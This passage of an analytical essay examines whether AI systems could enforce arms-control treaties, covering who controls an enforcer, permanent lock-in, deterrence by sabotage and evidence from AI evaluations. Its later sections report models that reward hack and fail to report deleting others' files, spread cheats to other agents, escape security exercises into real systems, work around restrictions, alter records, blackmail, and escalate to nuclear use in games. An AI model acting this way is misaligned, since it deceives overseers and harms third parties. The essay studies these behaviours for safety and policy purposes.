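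The tests would have to include constitutional crises. In several Latin American countries, the president, the congress and the supreme court have disagreed about who was acting lawfully, and the army has settled the dispute by picking a side. If the army were automated, its designers would in effect have made that choice years earlier, perhaps without noticing.

Shulman also suggests a way for rivals to agree on facts. Each could train its own AI to predict accurately, then examine the model's internal concepts to find out which claims it represents as true. If separate teams did this honestly, their models should usually give the same answers, much as scientists of different religions agree on the age of dinosaur fossils. This could help establish whether a plant had made a bomb. It would help less in a dispute about what an agreement allows, like the one over Iran's enrichment.

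### A president who orders the enforcer to ignore a violation

An example shows how hard it would be to control a shared enforcer. Suppose two rivals, A and B, give up their nuclear weapons and train an enforcer together. They run one copy in each country and give the enforcer drones that can disable a weapons plant. Both keep their ordinary armies, and they can change the rules only by agreement. Five years later, the enforcer finds a secret bomb plant in A, and A's president orders it to ignore the plant.

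If the enforcer obeys A's president, the treaty is worthless, so it has to refuse orders that come from only one side. The president might then send soldiers to seize the computers in A and engineers to retrain that copy. The designers could have given the enforcer enough force to defend the building, but A would then have a foreign-controlled army on its soil. They could instead have let the copy in B act alone, but B's government has the best chance of capturing that copy and could then gain control of all the drones. If both copies have to agree before the drones fly, the president can protect the plant by cutting the power to the copy in A.

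The off switch creates a similar problem.

| Who can switch the enforcer off | If A's president wants to protect the plant | If the enforcer malfunctions and attacks a lawful factory in A |
|---|---|---|
| Either government | A switches it off, and the ban ends | A can stop it at once |
| Both governments together | B refuses, and the drones disable the plant | B can keep it running |
| An independent panel | The president tries to win over the panel | A has to wait for a vote |
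| Nobody | The drones disable the plant | A has to fight it |

Letting either government switch the machine off is the safest choice if the machine malfunctions, but it gives the least protection against a government that cheats. The designers could reduce the damage by having the switch sound an alarm and release part of B's old arsenal to B, so that A's president would gain less by using it. But the weapons would still exist, and A could wait to shut the machine down until its own bombs were ready.

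If a panel were in charge, the two governments would compete for control of its members. Suppose it has three members from country A, three from country B and one neutral member. If decisions require four votes, either government can win by bribing or threatening the neutral member. If they require five, each government's three members can block any decision, which is the veto that divided the two sides in 1946. A panel with two members from each country and five neutral members could overrule both governments, but those five people would then control the most powerful force in the world.

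The president could also offer B a secret deal in which both governments keep a few bombs or use the drones against a third country. The enforcer would then have the consent of both parties, as the treaty requires. To prevent this, the treaty could require approval from two thirds of each parliament. But just over a third of either parliament could then stop the enforcer from dealing with a weapon that nobody foresaw when the treaty began.

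Finally, A's parliament might declare the president's order illegal and ask the enforcer to destroy the plant. If A's supreme court were divided, the enforcer would have to decide who represented A. No treaty could settle every such case in advance.

An enforcer whose drones can only disable weapons plants would do far less harm by mistake than one that holds nuclear bombs. But control of the drones would still be very valuable, because whoever seized it could disarm every rival and keep their own weapons.

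### Rules that could last for millions of years

Governments and treaties usually end because somebody defeats them, their leaders die, new technology changes society, or their own soldiers rebel. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could avoid all of these. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. The paper says such an institution could, for example, enforce a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction for at least millions of years.

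The institution would first have to preserve the rule. A written treaty may be unclear about whether it covers a weapon invented a thousand years later, but an AI that had spent a long time learning what the founders meant could apply their views to it. The institution could keep many copies of this AI and correct damaged ones by majority vote. If each of five copies independently had a 1% chance of an error, the chance that three or more had one would be about 0.001%. Copying would not correct a mistake that the founders had built into every copy.

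An AI's goals might also drift as it learned. For an important decision, the institution could start fresh copies of the AI with its original values, brief them in different ways, and let them debate before they voted. It could also test its working systems often and reset them. If some ideas still changed the copies' values, the institution could keep those ideas away from them and, in an extreme case, halt philosophy and technological progress.

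The conclusion rests on five assumptions.

| Assumption | Why the argument needs it | How the paper rates it |
|---|---|---|
| AGI exists | The institution no longer depends on people who age, quit or rebel | Taken as given |
| Developers can give AI the goals they intend | Otherwise the institution enforces something else | Unsolved, but probably achievable with enough time and effort |
| The goals do not drift | Small changes could add up over a very long time | More likely than not that an institution could prevent it |
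| Most of the world's economic and military powers agree | They have to set up the institution and arm it | Possible, with no claim that it is likely |
| Nobody else can match the institution's strength | A strong rival could destroy it | A dominant institution could stay dominant, except against aliens |

The paper expresses the most confidence that stability is feasible for millions of years on Earth, because a society could last that long in complete stagnation. It gives a chance of 20% or more that stability is feasible for trillions of years, which would require leaving Earth.

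Lasting for periods this long requires a very low yearly risk of failure. For an even chance of surviving a century, an institution's yearly risk can be at most about 1 in 144, and for a million years, about 1 in 1.4 million. To demonstrate the lower figure by trial with 95% confidence, the designers would need more than 4 million years of operation without a failure. They could run many copies in simulation, but a simulation leaves out any danger that nobody has thought of. The paper argues well that AI would remove the usual causes of collapse, but much less convincingly that no new ones would appear.

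Lock-in could also begin without anyone choosing it. The paper points out that a government might first want a few decades of stability, then use the same systems to extend that stability to centuries. With AI speeding up wars and inventions, leaders might want the first few decades of stability just to live out their own lives.

The rules would favour whoever had power when the rivals made their deal. If AI systems were personally loyal to a few leaders, those leaders could divide the world among themselves and make the division permanent. The paper argues instead for an institution that allows changes only from approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. That would let later generations correct a bad rule, but anyone who took control of the voting system could also change the rules.

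### Why the ban would have to cover AI itself

An enforcer can uphold a ban only while it is stronger than anything a party could use against it. If A secretly trained a much better AI, it might break into the enforcer's software or design weapons that the enforcer could not recognise. The rivals would therefore need limits on AI as well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with such limits. The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks, until researchers know how to make it safe. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared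 and monitored facility. Sixteen such chips would need about a week for 10²² operations and about two years for 10²⁴. The draft also restricts research, because better methods could weaken these limits. If they keep cutting the computing needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, then after four years the same chips could do the equivalent of that two-year run in a little over a week.

The United States and China would run the treaty through a council that decides by consensus, so either could block a challenge inspection of its own sites. The head of a technical body could tighten the rules immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The treaty's limits on training would also hinder the development of a shared enforcer, which might need a training run far above 10²⁴ FLOP. Rivals would have to build it before the limits took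 effect or allow a joint project. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored project as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions.

To check limits on large-scale computing, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers. Three use equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. If each layer had a 50% chance of catching a violation, all six would miss fewer than 2% of violations, and the three that rely on people would miss 12.5% on their own. Those three could start fairly soon, but the technical layers still have unsolved problems. Some chip features could also shut down computing, so they suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. That would protect against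 abuse by one government, but it would also let a violator's ally block a shutdown.

### Restraint through threats of sabotage

Governments have made little progress towards such a treaty. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) saw little sign, as of June 2026, of an AI arms control agreement involving the United States. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that the United States and China could manage without trusting each other if they agreed on warning signs and on brakes they could enforce. This leaves open who would apply the brakes to a great power that refused.

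In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that rival states restrain each other directly. If one state tried to dominate the world through AI, others would sabotage the attempt, with anything from a cyberattack on the training to a missile strike on the data centre. They would have a strong reason to act, because a state that controlled a superintelligence could threaten their survival, and one that lost control of it would endanger everybody. The expectation of sabotage would deter any state from trying. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

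This approach avoids the hardest problem with a shared enforcer, because no state has to give up its weapons or trust a machine built with its enemy. Each state watches its rivals, judges their actions and responds on its own. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states keep the threat stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting others see what happens inside them.

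But unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack everybody can see, sabotage has to come before the rival's project succeeds, so the attacker must judge what the rival intends. A data centre training a military AI may look much like one training a medical AI. Suppose two rivals each have a 2% chance per year of mistaking a harmless project for a bid for dominance and attacking it. The chance of at least one such attack within ten years is then about 33%. If both rivals have nuclear weapons, a single mistaken attack could start the war that the threat of sabotage was meant to prevent.

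Sabotage could also drive projects into hiding. Inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium after the country was bombed. A state whose data centre had been hit would likewise have good reason to hide the next one, and better training methods would make that easier. Sabotage may therefore work well once or twice, against projects that need enormous buildings, and less well after that.

A treaty could at least set limits on sabotage. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a party with credible evidence of a banned project could take "Protective Actions", from cyberattacks to military strikes. It would have to state its purpose publicly and stop when the threat was gone. The other parties would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review each action afterwards. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably veto a finding against itself.

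In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) proposes a delayed penalty for breaking an AI treaty. Manheim argues that any such treaty is vulnerable because the possible gain from breaking it is so large. Governments should therefore agree publicly that anyone who gains an advantage this way deserves to lose more than they gained. If somebody built a superintelligence anyway, it would have the agreement as a guide to putting things right. Making the agreement would take almost no resources, and it might deter a developer who was unsure of controlling the result, but it would not deter one who was confident of building a superintelligence that obeyed its maker.

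## How current AI systems behave when given rules and power

A shared enforcer would have to follow its own rules even when breaking one was the easiest way to finish a job. The closest evidence on whether AI can do this comes from tests of current models on other tasks, such as writing software, attacking simulated computer networks and playing the leaders of nuclear-armed states.

### Cheating on ordinary tasks

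AI agents are models that carry out tasks on their own, using tools such as web browsers. They sometimes cheat by passing the check that grades their work without doing the work properly, which researchers call reward hacking. An inspection agent could do this by copying last month's meter reading into this month's report.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often 20 models cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it. Across all 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in an average of 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%, but Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0%.

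The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, but even at the lowest cheating rate, 0.8% of tasks, an agent would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent inspections.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train models on them. A model might still recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may notice tests more often than the company believes. An AI enforcer that did this would follow its rules less reliably in use than in tests.

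A good score on one kind of task is also weak evidence of how a system will behave on another. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the tracker's best performer, in simulated cybersecurity exercises. The model attempted attacks outside the exercise more often than two older OpenAI models did, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The newer version may behave better, but a government that chose an enforcer from the tracker alone would not learn how that system behaves when its job includes hacking.

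In a wider study, AISI had an AI monitor read models' reasoning and actions and label anything the rules prohibited. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but treated its own exceptions as acceptable. The second pattern is especially worrying in an enforcer, which could know a treaty well and still decide that it did not apply in a particular case.

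### How one accepted cheat spreads

Agents that monitored a worldwide ban would probably read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on what happens when one of them cheats. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to pass the test, and required them to stop and explain if they could not finish.

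When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence, which told team members that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 team members cheated.

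Cheating became far more common once agents could see that a teammate had got away with it. The figures below come from several of the experiments, all run with the same OpenAI model.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
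| An accepted cheat and an honest agent's warning | 82% |
| A cheat with no label and an honest agent's warning | 20% |

Catching a cheat therefore did not undo its effect on agents that had seen it. This complicates enforcement, because inspectors need a record of past decisions to treat similar cases alike, and later agents could learn from that record which shortcuts work. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings arrive before acceptance. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop it from spreading.

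Replacing the agent with a new one reduced cheating. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to another problem, where the record was still empty, 70% of them cheated. The figure was 32% for agents that had never seen a cheat succeed, and 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but stayed at 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the cheating did not always last.

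The experiments covered only programming tasks, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. They also put pressure on agents to cheat, since an honest agent could never pass the faulty test. Inspection agents could face similar pressure if their software required a yes or no answer and counted "could not verify" as a failure.

Some models resisted copying cheats. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat, though with that many trials its true cheating rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the task.

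### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Agents can also fail as a team without any of them cheating. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same model, one acting as project manager and eight as programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient.

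In the test group of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching 27 cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. The agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money because no program could do both.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The second task was to build a news recommender that could gain readers by promoting misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models on that task, at 3 points. An operator could not have predicted either result by testing one agent alone.

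Most of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each team member leaves a problem to somebody else. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it. Adjusting for these three differences reduced the single agent's average advantage from 24 points to 4. This explanation fitted the news task less well.

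Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was for the manager to write a safety document and appoint one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work. A similar arrangement worked when teams wrote consulting proposals. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so the remedy may work less well with other models.

In arms control, one agent might track uranium, another read satellite images and a third follow purchases. Each could do its job well while nobody noticed that their combined data pointed to a bomb programme. A lead agent responsible for assessing all the data together would help, but it would also be the one a cheating government most wanted to take control of.

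### Why copies of one model are not independent inspectors

Extra inspectors, like repeated checks on a surveillance alert, help most when their mistakes are independent. Suppose each inspector has a 10% chance of missing a hidden weapons plant, and any inspector who notices it can raise the alarm. If five inspectors make independent mistakes, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

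Five copies of one AI model have the same training, so a disguise that fools one may fool them all. If 8% of plants have a disguise that fools every copy, the copies will miss at least 8% of plants, which is 8,000 times the rate for independent inspectors, and using a thousand copies would not help. A government that obtained the model could test disguises on its own copy until one worked.

Copies of the same model do not always give the same answer. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models each of their nuclear policy questions five times. On questions about escalating a crisis, a model's five answers all matched only 43% of the time. Asking several times can average out this random variation, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. The questions had no agreed right answers, so the study could not measure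 how many mistakes the copies shared.

An AI reviewer can still be a useful check on a narrow point when it is a copy of the model it reviews. In Vaid's experiment, the rule was explicit and the evidence was in the code, and such a reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. In the sepsis task, reviewers had to judge whether a whole program was safe, and review by copies did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems.

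Using models from several companies should help, but the models can share mistakes. Seven of the eight models that Jensen and colleagues tested, from American and Chinese developers, chose nuclear threats or strikes most often when advising North Korea. This may reflect how North Korea behaves or a prejudice the models share, and their agreement doesn't show which.

### Actions that reached real organisations

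Some models have broken limits outside simulations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. People were partly to blame, because the testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access when a configuration mistake had left them connected.

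A separate incident at AISI is harder to blame on a mistaken setting, because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. They asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In these tests and the earlier ones, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards Anthropic adds to its public models.

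In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported more cases, in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

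That remedy would not suit an enforcer, which needs live access to sensors and perhaps to weapons. The enforcer might also be restricted by a government's lawful refusal to let it into a military network. If it got around that refusal, the government could reasonably treat this as espionage or an attack.

Anthropic's search for such incidents shows the value and the weakness of automated monitoring. Its first search covered about 141,000 records of model activity and missed a group that included the fourth break-in. The company then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 153,000 hours. The wider search found no further incidents as serious as the four, but it relied on Claude to judge other Claude models, which might share its blind spots.

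Outside reviewers can reduce this problem if they have enough access. Anthropic's risk report covers misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had raised its rating of this risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

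This offers little reassurance about an enforcer, which would need to be highly capable and would have dangerous equipment. The terms of the review would not suit a treaty either, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's own report and the company could have vetoed publication. They say Anthropic removed nothing and that they did not change their conclusions, but a rival government would want inspectors who did not need permission from those they inspected.

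### Language models in nuclear crises

An enforcer might have only minutes to decide how to respond to a threat. In 2024, two groups of researchers found that language models tended to escalate simulated conflicts, and one group found them more aggressive than human experts. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns.

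On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and privately chose what they would actually do. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more extreme one to imitate an accident, and only the player whose move had changed knew it was unintended.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated choices that were already extreme. Rivals de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, which included threats, and after 18% of those that involved actual nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight available concessions.

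GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline, where final defeat was visibly close. The losing side in a fist fight has the same incentive to reach for a weapon. Testing GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have made it seem much more restrained than it was.

Claude's behavior in small disputes was also a poor guide to its behavior in large ones. At low levels of conflict, it did what it had announced 84% of the time, but at higher levels it went further than it had announced in 60–70% of its actions. A government that came to trust an AI enforcer over minor violations could be badly wrong about how it would respond to a hidden bomb.

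Simulated play may not predict real conduct. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial", and in some the model was told that its opportunity might not come again. A model that launches a fictional missile may be acting as a person does in a board game. The model also played a national leader trying to win, whereas an enforcer would be instructed to uphold a treaty. The size of the deadline effect is uncertain because there were only 21 games and the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios.

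Models chose nuclear strikes far less often in a study by Jensen and colleagues. The models gave about 380,000 responses to 151 scenarios written by experts, picking each response from a fixed set of answers. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its responses on escalation. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8–22%.

The two results are closer than they look, because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. In Payne's study, the two players together made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include at least one use. The rest of the difference may come from the pressure of a rival who fights back, or from the different models and scenarios.

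The benchmark also included 25 scenarios about whether to cooperate with an arms control agreement. GLM, a Chinese model, declined to cooperate in 72% of its answers and Gemini in 69%, while ERNIE, another Chinese model, cooperated in 59%. The fixed answer choices probably exaggerated the refusals. When the researchers allowed "none of the above" on a sample of these questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 responses and each time proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

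Random variation would be a problem for an enforcer even if its average judgement were good. On 24% of the escalation questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A government deciding whether to cheat needs to know what will follow. If the response changes from one run to the next, it is hard to rely on it to deter cheating or to protect against unjust punishment.

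### Training models on reasons for good conduct

Some evidence suggests that developers can teach AI models better conduct that carries over to situations outside the training examples. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misconduct in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents explaining the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and the reasons for them.

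Training on cases that closely resembled the test worked less well, raising scores on that test but not improving the results of separate audits. This matters for a treaty because a cheating government would look for situations the enforcer's designers had not foreseen. An enforcer that had learned only a list of violations would be easier to get around than one that had learned what the treaty was for.

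Earlier Claude models resorted to blackmail in some fictional tests. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic blames internet text portraying AI as evil and determined to survive, and says it has removed the behaviour from newer models. But case studies on Anthropic's alignment blog describe other kinds of misconduct, in which agents altered records, hid a change to a program or protected another model against a user's instructions. An AI inspector that altered records could do more damage than one that made threats, because the changes might go unnoticed.

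The success that Kutasov and colleagues report may also be hard to repeat. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Designers would therefore have to test an enforcer on disputes very unlike its training examples.
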